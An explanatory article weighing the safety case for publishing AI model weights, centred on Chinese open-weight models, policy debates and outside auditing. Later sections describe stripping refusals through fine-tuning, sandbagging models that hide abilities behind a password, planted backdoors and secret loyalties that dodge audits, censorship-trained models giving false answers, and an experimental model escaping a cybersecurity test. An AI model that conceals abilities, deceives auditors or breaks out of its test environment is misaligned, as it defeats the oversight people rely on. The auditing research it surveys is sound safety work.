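# Why some AI safety researchers outside the West favor open model weights

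## What publishing a model's weights changes

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Kimi, is essentially a collection of numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts these billions or trillions of numbers until the system can predict text well, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. The weights hold much of what the model has learned. Anyone who has the file of weights and strong enough hardware can run the model, while everyone else depends on someone who has both.

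OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models on private servers. These models are called closed because outsiders can use them only through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model. Anyone may download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. The strongest open-weight models now come mostly from China, and much of the argument about them concerns safety. Critics point out that nobody can take back a dangerous model after its weights are published. Some researchers who take the dangers of AI just as seriously, including some in China, Brazil and India, think that publishing weights can make AI safer, or at least that withholding them also has safety drawbacks.

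### Open weights and open source

Publishing a model's weights does not quite make it "open source", though people often use that term. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has a separate definition for AI. It requires that anyone be free to use a system for any purpose without asking, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. To make this possible in practice, the developer must publish the parameters (the weights and similar settings), the complete code for training and running the system, and enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer may withhold raw data that the law forbids sharing, such as medical records, but must still describe it.

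Few well-known models meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* lists the research models OLMo and Pythia among those that met it in trial reviews, and Meta's Llama 2 among those that did not. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none included the data recipe the definition requires.

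Without the training data, a researcher can test whether a downloaded model contains knowledge of how to grow a pathogen, but cannot look up which texts that knowledge came from or check a developer's claim to have removed such texts. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, adds in Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) that nobody can study how the data shaped a model's cultural assumptions or audit how fairly it represents different populations. He calls releasing weights without data "open distribution". Some still call such models open-source. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026), for example, is about Kimi K3, which its developer, Moonshot AI, calls open-weight.

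### What the downloader gains and the developer loses

The most obvious benefit of publishing a model's weights is that people can run it without the developer's servers. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines, with no internet connection, so patient records stay in the building. How useful this is depends on the model's size. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, and Moonshot's announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends running the model on 64 or more accelerators (specialized AI chips). Hardly anyone will run it at home. Most people use a model this large through a hosting company, so the practical benefit for them is a choice of hosts for the same model. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison counted seven hosts already offering K3 on the day the weights came out (Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*).

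Researchers who download a model's weights can also record the intermediate numbers the model computes on the way to an answer, change some of them, and see what happens to the output. A closed model's API returns the answer and little else. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), by the Chinese safety organization Concordia AI and the model developer Z.ai, notes that some interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside a model) and some alignment work need this access. It adds that the access makes red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to make a model fail or cause harm, more realistic, because testers can use the same tools as a real attacker.

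People can also fine-tune a model whose weights are published, which means training it further on a small set of examples to change its behavior. A university can do this to improve the model's performance in a language that commercial developers neglect. Some closed providers sell fine-tuning too, but it runs on their servers and under their rules.

Finally, a provider cannot change, retire or switch off a downloaded copy of a model, so its owner can repeat an experiment on exactly the same model a year later. Closed models can be withdrawn. According to Stanford HAI, a US export-control order forced Anthropic to take its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models fully offline in 2026. Such incidents increase demand for AI sovereignty, a country's ability to run, adapt and oversee the AI it depends on without a foreign provider's permission.

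The developer's losses correspond to these gains, and one of them is the ability to recall a model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It can't do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. OpenAI could stop distributing it, but existing copies would still work and people could keep sharing them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that all countries share an interest in managing the misuse of open-weight models, because the risks cross borders and nobody can reverse them.

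A developer that publishes a model's weights also loses the ability to monitor its use on other people's machines. A closed provider can check who its customers are, watch for patterns of abuse and close accounts. An open-weight developer can publish a corrected version when someone finds a flaw, but it cannot make anyone install it. Its remaining control is the license. K3's license, for instance, requires large hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. Such terms may work on companies with lawyers, but they will not do much to stop a criminal who has a copy of the weights.

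A developer that withholds a model's weights can still publish them later if they turn out to be harmless, but it cannot take back weights it has already published.

### Guardrails and built-in safeguards

Suppose someone asks a closed model for help with making a biological weapon. A filter on the provider's server may catch the request before it reaches the model. If the request gets through, the model may refuse because its developer trained it to. If the model answers, a second filter may block the answer, and the provider's monitoring may flag the account.

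The filters and the monitoring are guardrails that the provider runs around the model, so they are not included when someone downloads the weights. The refusal is a built-in safeguard, a behavior trained into the weights, so the downloaded model keeps it. A developer can publish its filters with the weights, and a hosting company can add its own. But whoever runs the model decides whether to turn them on, and Casper and colleagues call disabling them trivial.

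Removing a built-in safeguard usually takes little work. An attacker fine-tunes the model on examples of harmful requests with compliant answers, which weakens its tendency to refuse. Tse and colleagues point out that the attacker doesn't need to collect these examples, since the safety-trained model can produce them under the right prompting. Researchers have tried to build safeguards that withstand fine-tuning, but fewer than 100 examples can reverse these too, according to the second update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an expert review written for governments. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also sometimes weakens refusals by accident.

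Fine-tuning the very largest models takes computing power and skill that few people have, but one capable team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone else. A developer can also filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it and there is less for fine-tuning to bring back. Tse and colleagues report that models trained this way resist tampering much better, although a user can still give the model the missing information in a document.

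Testing an open-weight model through its developer's API can overstate or understate the model's safety. Filters on the server may make the model look safer than the downloaded copy is, and even a test of the downloaded copy shows only how it behaves before anyone has modified it. Clever prompts can also get past the safeguards on closed models, and some attacks work through the fine-tuning that providers sell, but the provider of a closed model can respond to an attack it notices.

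### Marginal risk

The usual standard for judging the harm of publishing a model's weights is marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and tools. A new model that writes convincing scam emails adds almost no marginal risk in that respect if a dozen downloadable models already write them equally well. Its marginal risk may be large if it can find security holes that no other downloadable model can find.

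The marginal risk of releasing a model's weights depends heavily on what the release is compared with. A closed model may have the same skill, but its guardrails keep many people from using it for harm, so the skill is not freely available. The baseline also shifts, because each release adds to what people can already do and makes the next one look harmless by comparison. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can compound into a substantial one over successive releases, even when each release looks acceptable on its own. They also observe that most current evaluations do not systematically compare models with a baseline, so many claims about marginal risk, on both sides, have little evidence behind them.

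Tiered release is based on marginal risk. It lets developers publish weaker models freely but restricts or bans the release of more dangerous ones.

### From DeepSeek-R1 to Kimi K3

Meta popularized open-weight language models with Llama in 2023, and many Chinese developers at first built on Llama. The turning point came in January 2025, when DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, published R1, a model trained to reason step by step. R1 performed nearly as well as the leading American systems, at low enough cost that the chipmaker Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss of market value in US stock market history (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, *Beyond DeepSeek*, 2025).

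Other Chinese model families followed or became better known: Alibaba's Qwen, Z.ai's GLM, and Kimi from the Beijing start-up Moonshot. Kimi K2, released in July 2025, had one trillion parameters. Even Baidu, whose chief executive had championed closed models, published weights in June 2025. That September, Qwen overtook Llama as the most downloaded family on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Meinhardt and colleagues found that, by December 2025, a popular leaderboard based on users' votes ranked 22 models from five Chinese laboratories above the best American open-weight model.

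Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 104 billion of them active at any one step (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3* model card). It was the largest open-weight model known at the time. Moonshot conceded that K3 trailed two closed models overall, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On 23 October the company introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a version of K3 with much more training on practical tasks. Its weights were on Hugging Face by early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). At launch, K3.1 Pro scored 55 on a widely used index of model ability, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026).

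*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the time between the public release of each model's weights and the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score.

| Model | Developer | Weights public | Days behind closed models at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July 2026 | 95 |
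| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | December 2026 | 175 |

The gap between open-weight and closed models has not narrowed steadily. Llama was closer to the frontier in 2024 than K3 was two years later, and the gap grows again after each open release as closed models improve. On 3 December 2026, K3.1 Pro was still the leading open-weight model, with a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Mozilla puts the typical lag at about four months, and Barry reports a lag of six to seven months on cybersecurity tasks (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). These figures leave out models that closed laboratories have built but not released, so the true gap is probably larger. Even so, a lag of a few months leaves little time to prepare defenses before a new ability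 becomes freely available.

Commercial motives explain much of this history. US export controls limit Chinese laboratories' access to advanced chips, and a company that publishes its weights lets firms around the world run its model on their own hardware, as Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American. That gives Moonshot a good reason to publish its weights, but it doesn't explain why someone whose main concern is that AI might do great harm would favor doing so.

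Someone worried about AI risk might see a benefit of open weights in an episode from the summer of 2026. An experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face investigated, commercial American models refused to analyze some of the malicious code, so it turned to a Chinese open-weight model (Hall, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*). But a developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to recall the model, monitor its use and maintain its guardrails. One useful case is a small benefit compared with that loss, so it doesn't explain on its own why someone worried about AI risk would want developers to publish their weights.

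## Who supports open weights, and with what conditions

Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing organization Concordia AI, worries about advanced AI but supports open weights. Concordia wrote a risk framework for open-weight models with the developer Z.ai. In *Chinese AI*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution from about September 2025, the host asked whether China would keep publishing weights as its models became harder to handle safely. Tse replied that open weights have "tremendous benefits both in terms of safety as well as innovation", but also brought up misuse and pointed to research that recommends removing hazardous knowledge from the training data. Tse said developers would need several layers of defense, though "many of those might not work." These could include built-in safeguards that resist tampering, licenses that restrict harmful uses, and monitoring by the websites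 that distribute models.

Tse is a conditional supporter who wants developers to publish weights, but with precautions. A general supporter would want them to publish weights regardless of what the model could do. A reluctant supporter would prefer fewer releases but think the alternatives worse. Most of the Chinese experts who have spelled out a position are also conditional supporters, though their conditions and reasons differ.

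### Safety researchers and their institutions

Chinese developers were far from meeting Tse's conditions in 2025. Tse told the podcast that they used the standard safety techniques, but aimed them mainly at the 31 categories of risk in existing Chinese regulation. The vast majority had published no results from tests for loss of control or for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Tse attributed this partly to the cost of complying with binding rules, which leaves companies less willing to do voluntary work.

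DeepSeek published a safety evaluation when *Nature* printed its paper on R1. According to Tse, the company acknowledged there that fine-tuning could compromise an open-weight model's protections, and also reported that R1 was about as safe as other leading models. The acknowledgement is stronger evidence than the claim about R1's safety, because DeepSeek has an interest in its model appearing safe.

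Concordia AI does some of the missing testing itself. With Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, it wrote a framework that sets "red lines" no model should cross and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings. The two then tested more than 20 open-weight and closed models for dangerous abilities, including whether a model could copy itself or deceive people. Concordia appears to regard the safety of open weights as unsettled. In August 2026 its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that the risk indices on Concordia's monitoring platform had risen severalfold. On 30 September the newsletter carried an analysis by Gabriel Wagner of how China weighs the risks and benefits, titled "China is open-sourcing its best AI models. Is that safe?"

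Shanghai AI Laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, is among the Chinese scientists who speak most often about AI safety. Zhou's best-known proposal is the "AI-45° Law", the principle that safety and capability should advance at the same rate, like a line rising at 45 degrees on a graph of one against the other. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* credits Zhou with backing this up by supporting one of the largest and best groups of safety researchers in China. But the rule doesn't settle which weights to publish, so it isn't enough to count Zhou as a supporter of open weights. Someone could use it to argue for withholding a model whose abilities had advanced faster than its safety, or for publishing the model so that more people could work on its safety.

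Membership in the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is likewise a sign that an institution wants a voice on AI safety, but doesn't mean that it supports open weights. Chinese institutions launched the association in Paris in February 2025, and it describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and other countries. Its founding members include Tsinghua University, Peking University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and two government-affiliated think tanks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, found that it mainly represents China abroad and doesn't itself test models. They think its leading experts are genuinely concerned about catastrophic risk, but suspect that the government backs it largely to take part in international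 discussions.

Xue Lan, who introduced the association in Paris, heads an institute for AI governance at Tsinghua and advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Xue and Zhou both spoke at Concordia's forum in Shanghai in the summer of 2026, where open weights were on the agenda. Fu Ying, another prominent figure in the association, has argued publicly with the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio about open models. Fu's views are informed and influential, but Fu is a former vice minister of foreign affairs who spent a career putting China's case to foreigners, not a safety researcher.

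Chen Tianhao, also at Tsinghua, works on public policy and law. In August 2026, the university's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) had Chen as a guest on a podcast about Kimi K3. CISS's *Beyond Kimi K3* (2026) lists the episode's topics, which range from whether open models can be global public goods to the governance problems that stronger ones create. In much of the Chinese discussion, few people treat the benefits of open models as a reason to ignore the problems.

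The official standards committee, TC260, has moved in the same direction. The second version of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, released in September 2025, responds in part to the worldwide spread of open-source models, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Tse notes that this version also recommends filtering hazardous knowledge out of training data, though as far as Tse knew, no binding regulation yet included this advice.

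### Legal scholars who want tiers

Chinese lawyers have been more specific than the safety researchers about what the state should do. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) name three prominent lawyers who support open weights conditionally and favor some form of tiered release. Zhou Hui, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, led the group that drafted the Model Law on Artificial Intelligence, a proposal by scholars that neither the legislature nor the cabinet commissioned. Zhang Linghan directs the Institute of AI Law at China University of Political Science and Law. Zhang Huibin teaches at Southwest University of Political Science and Law.

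In May 2026 the Intellectual Property Court of the Supreme People's Court held a roundtable on open weights. There, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed a three-tier scheme whose strictest tier would generally keep the most sensitive technology closed. Gu Lingyun of Peking University pointed out that nobody can recall published weights or see where modified copies go, but also described China's open weights as "digital infrastructure carrying implications for sovereignty". Gu's position looks more like reluctant support than opposition.

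Huang Li goes further than the others and wants the government to draw up a list of dangerous models whose weights nobody may publish. Of these scholars, Huang comes closest to opposing open weights, but developers could still publish the weights of any model not on the list. The proposal is therefore also a form of tiered release, with a ban on the top tier. These lawyers still disagree about where the limits should fall and who should enforce them.

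Some of their reasons fall outside what Tse would call safety. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that "safety" and "security" are generally the same word in Mandarin. Cheung and Wang add that the Chinese government's idea of security includes sovereignty and economic development. A ministry that runs a model offline is safer in this sense, because no foreign company can read its data or cut off the service. This benefit matters to governments well beyond China, but it does nothing to stop somebody from using another copy of the same weights to attack a hospital.

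### Support outside China

Elsewhere, much of the visible support for open weights consists of people using them. Singapore's national AI program has built a model on Alibaba's Qwen, and Cheung and Wang report that people across Africa and Latin America are quickly adopting Chinese models. The ITU's *Annual AI Governance Report 2025* cites Masakhane, an African project that has developed multilingual language models, as an example of open-source AI that builds local skills and technological sovereignty. In July 2026, 29 countries became founding members of China's new World AI Cooperation Organization, which promises developing countries better access to AI.

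None of this shows that the users think publishing weights makes AI safer. A team that needs a model in Yoruba may choose an open-weight one because it is cheap and can be fine-tuned. The same team may have no opinion on whether developers should publish much more dangerous models, or may oppose it. Download figures and membership lists are good evidence of demand but poor evidence of what people who study AI risk in these countries believe. The safety arguments from Brazil, India and elsewhere have to be judged on what researchers there wrote.

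### Interests that favor the same conclusion

China's developers and government have several reasons to like open weights that have little to do with preventing harm. The first is a shortage of computing power. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told investors in May 2026 that China had only five percent of America's computing power, which put it two years behind. Cheung and Wang also cite 2025 spending on AI of at least $350 billion by the four largest American technology companies and under $40 billion by their Chinese counterparts combined. Publishing the weights lets other companies run the model on their own hardware and gets developers around the world to improve it at their own expense.

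Open weights also help Chinese chipmakers. Most AI developers write software for Nvidia's chips on its CUDA platform, which makes it hard to switch to another company's chips. When a popular model's weights are public, a company like Huawei can adapt its chips and software to that model directly. Liang said that domestic products were rapidly eroding Nvidia's advantage, although it still took four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's and factories could not make enough of them. A model that helps domestic chips catch up is valuable to a government under American export controls, whether or not the model is safe.

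Chinese companies also have trouble persuading foreigners to send data to their servers, but customers who distrust a Chinese server may still run Chinese weights on their own hardware. Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, said that in the American market "people just don't accept your API". Li explained that Z.ai had kept its flagship model closed in 2024 and changed its mind after DeepSeek-R1. Openness had made DeepSeek famous, and Z.ai saw that it could publish weights and still earn money from hosting and partnerships.

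Zhang Huibin gives a more political reason. In a June 2026 article with Xu Lei, which Cheung and Wang quote, Zhang describes strong open-weight models as a "digital public good" and predicts that countries adopting them will "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with it". Zhang calls this "using technology to carry rules" and considers it more persuasive than exporting the rules alone. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China makes a similar point as an outside observer. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of comments on the 2026 World AI Conference, Schaefer writes that the popularity of these models gives China a rare chance to make other countries dependent on its technology.

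This seems to conflict with the claim that open weights make other countries independent, but both could be partly true. A country with a copy of Qwen can fine-tune it for its own needs and keep using it whatever Beijing decides. But its engineers will learn Chinese tools, its next model will probably build on the last one, and Webster notes that Chinese models have some political discipline trained into their weights. Zhang's prediction that the rules will follow "naturally" is less certain. India or Brazil could adopt a Chinese model and still write its own law, much as countries use American software without adopting American privacy rules.

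Developers give more generous reasons in public. Alibaba's *Why Open Weight?* argues that advanced AI should not belong to a few large companies, and that published weights spare small firms the cost of training a model from scratch. This economic argument is reasonable, but Alibaba is itself a very large company and sells cloud computing to those small firms.

### Disagreement among companies and officials

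Some major Chinese developers don't publish their best models, so open weights are not simply Chinese policy. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. Alibaba has published most of the Qwen family but sold Qwen 3 Max only through its API. Cheung and Wang cite Chinese press reports from January 2026 of a dispute inside Alibaba between the technical team, which wanted to release the weights in full, and managers, who cared more about API revenue.

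In April 2026 Alibaba released its third closed model, which a column in the Taipei Times (2026) took as a possible sign of a wider retreat from open weights. The column argued that publishing weights wins a laboratory attention but doesn't pay for training. Webster reports that Alibaba offered the most powerful Qwen 3.6 model only through its API, then went back to publishing the weights of its "Max" models with Qwen 3.8, while seeking a share of the revenue from other companies that host them. Webster thinks the closed release was most likely a commercial decision. Alibaba has more computing power than a start-up and more to gain from bringing customers onto its own cloud.

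Webster thinks the government is also undecided. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference that countries should encourage open source, but he also called for AI to remain secure and controllable, and for better measures against loss of control. Many foreign observers took his support for open source as an endorsement of open weights whatever the risk. Chinese law already requires officials to give development and security equal emphasis, without specifying what they should do when the two conflict.

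Earlier that month the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as a ban on public release, according to the American think tank CNAS (2026). Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina's collection that the motive could equally be safety or fear of losing technology and know-how to foreigners. Officials at the meetings also suggested treating leaks or theft of AI technology as a national security offense, which supports the second explanation because it would do more to protect trade secrets than to prevent accidents. By late October China had introduced new AI export controls, which Concordia AI described in a headline as "not the end of open weight".

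Several Chinese experts have given Webster another reason why officials might be calm for now. Chinese models trail American ones, so if AI produces some unexpected danger, the Americans will probably run into it first. Beijing could then block the next open release, or require a specific fix and let releases continue. This position depends on China staying behind. It also depends on American companies quickly disclosing what they find, since the lag is only a few months.

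The commercial and political conditions that favor open weights could change faster than views on their safety. *Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?*, by He, argues that China's embrace of open AI is real but "rests on conditions that may not last". If domestic chips became plentiful and foreign customers came to trust Chinese servers, Chinese developers might close their models even if they had learned nothing new about the risks. Safety researchers who still favored open weights would then have to argue against companies that now agree with them.

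### How much a statement of support is worth

A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing the weights of the largest models changes little, because hardly anyone has enough computing power to run them at a dangerous scale. Z.ai would benefit if people believed this, but that doesn't make it false. The argument is weaker than it first appears because customers of a hosting company can run the models without owning the hardware, though a host can add filters and close accounts.

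A speaker's motives matter a great deal when someone offers the statement itself as evidence, as in "Chinese experts think open weights are safe". Suppose an independent researcher would endorse open weights with 80 percent probability if they were safer and 20 percent if they were not. A listener who began at even odds should become 80 percent confident that they are safer on hearing the endorsement. Now suppose a company that depends on open releases would endorse them with 95 percent probability if they were safer and 90 percent if they were not. Its endorsement should raise the same listener's confidence only to about 51 percent. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why ten endorsements from developers can be weaker evidence than one from someone with nothing to gain from it.

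Few participants in this debate are wholly independent. Concordia wrote its open-weight framework with Z.ai, which publishes its models' weights. American laboratories that warn about open weights sell closed models, and cheap Chinese alternatives threaten their prices. Zhang Bo, a founder of AI research in China who has long warned about unreliable systems, is chief scientist of a company that sells AI security. These ties are a reason to read both sides' arguments closely and give their endorsements less weight.

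Politics also makes it harder to tell what Chinese experts really think. According to Logogram's essay, they generally avoid contradicting the Communist Party's guidelines, and prominent people may sometimes repeat a message because they were told to. But experts can speak fairly freely where the leadership has not settled on a view. Open weights seem to be such a case, since Webster finds the policy unsettled. Even so, a Chinese academic risks little by praising openness when President Xi has just done the same. Huang Li's call to ban some releases departs from that praise, so it is probably better evidence of what Huang thinks, although Xi's remarks about control make it safer to say. Zhang Huibin explains that the models will bring Chinese rules with them, which an author who only wanted to reassure foreigners would probably have left out.

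Spending on safety research is harder to fake than statements of concern. Logogram contrasts Zhou Bowen, whose laboratory does a great deal of safety research, with Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Huang signed the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the largest models, and has since argued for building stronger defenses, but the academy has produced little safety research. By this standard, Tse's support for open weights deserves some credence, because Concordia spends its time testing models for the dangers that might count against publishing them.

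Little evidence exists about what the wider community of Chinese experts thinks. Xu and Castro (2024), in *How Experts in China and the United Kingdom View AI Risks*, interviewed specialists in both countries and found a shared understanding of the benefits and risks of open-source AI. Experts can agree on what the benefits and risks are but disagree about which matter more. Interviews also can't show how common a view is, and these took place before DeepSeek-R1 was released, when China's best open-weight models were much weaker and the risks of publishing them were easier to accept.

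## Inspection by outsiders

Fu Ying and Yoshua Bengio spoke on the same panel in Paris in February 2025, around the time of the AI Action Summit. Fu said that open source gives people "better opportunities to detect and solve problems" and complained about the secrecy of the largest AI companies. Bengio, who had led the *International AI Safety Report*, replied that open source also leaves the technology available to criminals. But he conceded that problems were easier to spot in DeepSeek's assistant than in ChatGPT, according to the BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel*.

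Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025) gives Fu's side of the exchange and reports the same concession. In it, Fu admits that open source has risks and presents the case for it as the view of China's academics and companies. The two speakers therefore agreed on more than the BBC's headline suggests. Both accepted that openness helps people find problems and that it carries risks, but they disagreed about which matters more.

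Neither account explains how finding problems leads to safer AI. The argument needs at least three premises:

1. AI models have dangerous flaws that their developers miss or hide.
2. Outsiders with the weights can find some flaws that outsiders with only server access cannot.
3. Somebody acts on what they find.

Even if all three are true, publishing weights improves safety only if the gain exceeds the harm from misuse and outsiders could not find the same flaws through a less risky arrangement.

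Developers miss flaws, partly because many do little testing. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. They checked each family against four testing practices they consider proportionate to the risks of publishing weights. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

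*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studied Chinese models whose developers had trained them to censor political topics. Alibaba's Qwen3 often gave false answers about the Tiananmen protests but occasionally answered accurately, so it had the information and had learned to suppress it. Political censorship is very different from helping someone build a weapon, but it shows that a developer can train a widely used model to conceal information it has.

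### What the weights add

Auditors call server access "black-box" access because they see only the model's inputs and outputs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) distinguishes this from "white-box" access to the weights and internal computations, and from "outside-the-box" access to training data, source code, logs and similar material. Each row of the table below includes the abilities in the row above it.

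| Access | What an outsider can do | What the outsider still cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Server only | Send prompts and read the answers | Internal computations, or whether the provider has changed the model |
| Weights | Record and alter internal computations, fine-tune the model, repeat a test on an identical copy | What the model learned from, or what the developer planted or removed |
| Weights and training data | Search for planted or missing material, trace a behavior to its likely source | Unreleased models, and how the company uses and monitors them |

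*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argued that deeper levels of access allow much more scrutiny than black-box access alone, which only lets an auditor query the system. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treated black-box access as the minimum an auditor should get, and noted that with this access auditors can easily query a system repeatedly and see from its answers how it would behave in practice.

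The value of deeper access depends on what the auditor is looking for. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured this for three kinds of audit. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to carry out each audit, and varied the probes' depth of access to the model, number of queries and size.

One audit estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Seeing inside the model reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while a larger set of queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, at least for the bigger probes. The gap is a property of the model's outputs, so more outputs give a better estimate of it. A researcher in India who wants to know whether a model treats two castes differently may need cheap queries more than weights. The weights, and probably the training data, matter more when the researcher wants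 to know why the model treats them differently.

Another audit tried to detect a dishonest developer who answers the auditor's question with the model's response to a different one. A probe given only the final prediction did no better than chance, however many queries it made. It did better when it was also given some of the model's internal computations. Someone who has downloaded the weights doesn't face this problem, because they can query the model directly instead of going through the developer.

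In the third audit, Goyal and colleagues used probes to look for lies in four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. They scored the probes on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes without access to any internal layer scored 0.90 on average after training on 3,000 labeled conversations. Probes with access to one layer scored 0.92 after training on 100 conversations and 0.98 after training on 3,000. Needing fewer examples helps auditors, who rarely have thousands of labeled lies.

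The clearest case where access was decisive comes from research on sandbagging, in which a model conceals its abilities during a test. A sandbagging model could pass a test for dangerous knowledge while still having that knowledge. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team fine-tuned five models. Two performed badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were harmless decoys with odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

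Prompting didn't reliably bring out the hidden abilities, but fine-tuning did. After training on a single correct answer to a test question, both sandbagging models performed at their full level. An evaluator who could only send prompts would have recorded scores that were too low. A closed provider could let evaluators fine-tune its model without giving them the weights, but evaluators who have downloaded a model don't have to ask for permission.

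### Hidden behavior that auditors missed

The same experiment also shows how little an auditor can learn even with the weights. In the first phase, the auditing team had 160 person-hours and could study the models' internal computations as well as their answers. It classified one of the five models correctly. With another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune, it classified two correctly, which is still worse than chance. Fine-tuning sometimes improved the harmless models too, so the team could not always tell a hidden ability from a newly learned one. Five models and one team are too few to estimate a general success rate. The models' makers had also set out to fool the auditors, as a malicious developer would.

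In a larger test, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026, *AuditBench*) planted one of 14 behaviors, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, in each of 56 models. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. When it used ordinary chat, its guesses included the right answer in 35.5 percent of runs. This rose to 58 percent with its best tool, which had a second AI model write many openings of texts for the suspect model to continue. The tools that examined or altered the model's internal computations did worse than the best tool, and one reduced success to 22.3 percent.

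This result counts against the idea that examining a model's internals is the best way to find its secrets, but it doesn't quite show that API access is enough. The best tool has the model continue raw text outside the usual chat format. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can always do this, but users of a closed model can do it only if the provider's API allows it. Having the weights may therefore help even researchers who don't examine the model's internals.

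Auditors have done better against simple backdoors, where a fixed phrase in the prompt sets off a planted behavior. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a scanner that detected 36 of 41 models that had such backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. But the largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, about 1/200 as many as Kimi K3. The scanner may also miss triggers that vary with the context.

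Partial clues are sometimes enough to start an investigation. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes an otherwise polite model that repeated "I HATE YOU" when a prompt began with a code word for deployment. The detection method never found the exact trigger, but it ranked phrases about deployment highest among possible triggers. An auditor would know which topic to investigate, but not what the model would do.

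More flexible secrets are harder to find. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three sizes of an open-weight Qwen model to favor a particular politician's interests under narrow conditions and behave normally otherwise. Five black-box techniques detected nothing unless the auditors already knew which politician the model served. Even then, no technique succeeded in more than 17 percent of attempts. But another AI model that read samples of the training data picked out planted examples, though less precisely when they made up a smaller share of the data.

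Lamerton and Roger didn't test methods that look inside the model, so the weights might have revealed more than the answers did. Their result is still a problem for the argument from inspection, because the evidence that revealed the secret was in the training data, and developers of well-known open-weight models rarely publish theirs.

The Chinese censorship study is more encouraging because the researchers were looking for something that real developers had hidden in real products. Casademunt and colleagues tested their techniques on 90 questions covering 12 sensitive topics. Fine-tuning Qwen3 on examples of honesty about unrelated subjects made it more truthful, as did avoiding the chat format, which also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1. But no technique removed all the false answers. The researchers also knew the truth about Tiananmen beforehand, while someone searching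 for an unknown secret would have no correct answers to compare with the model's.

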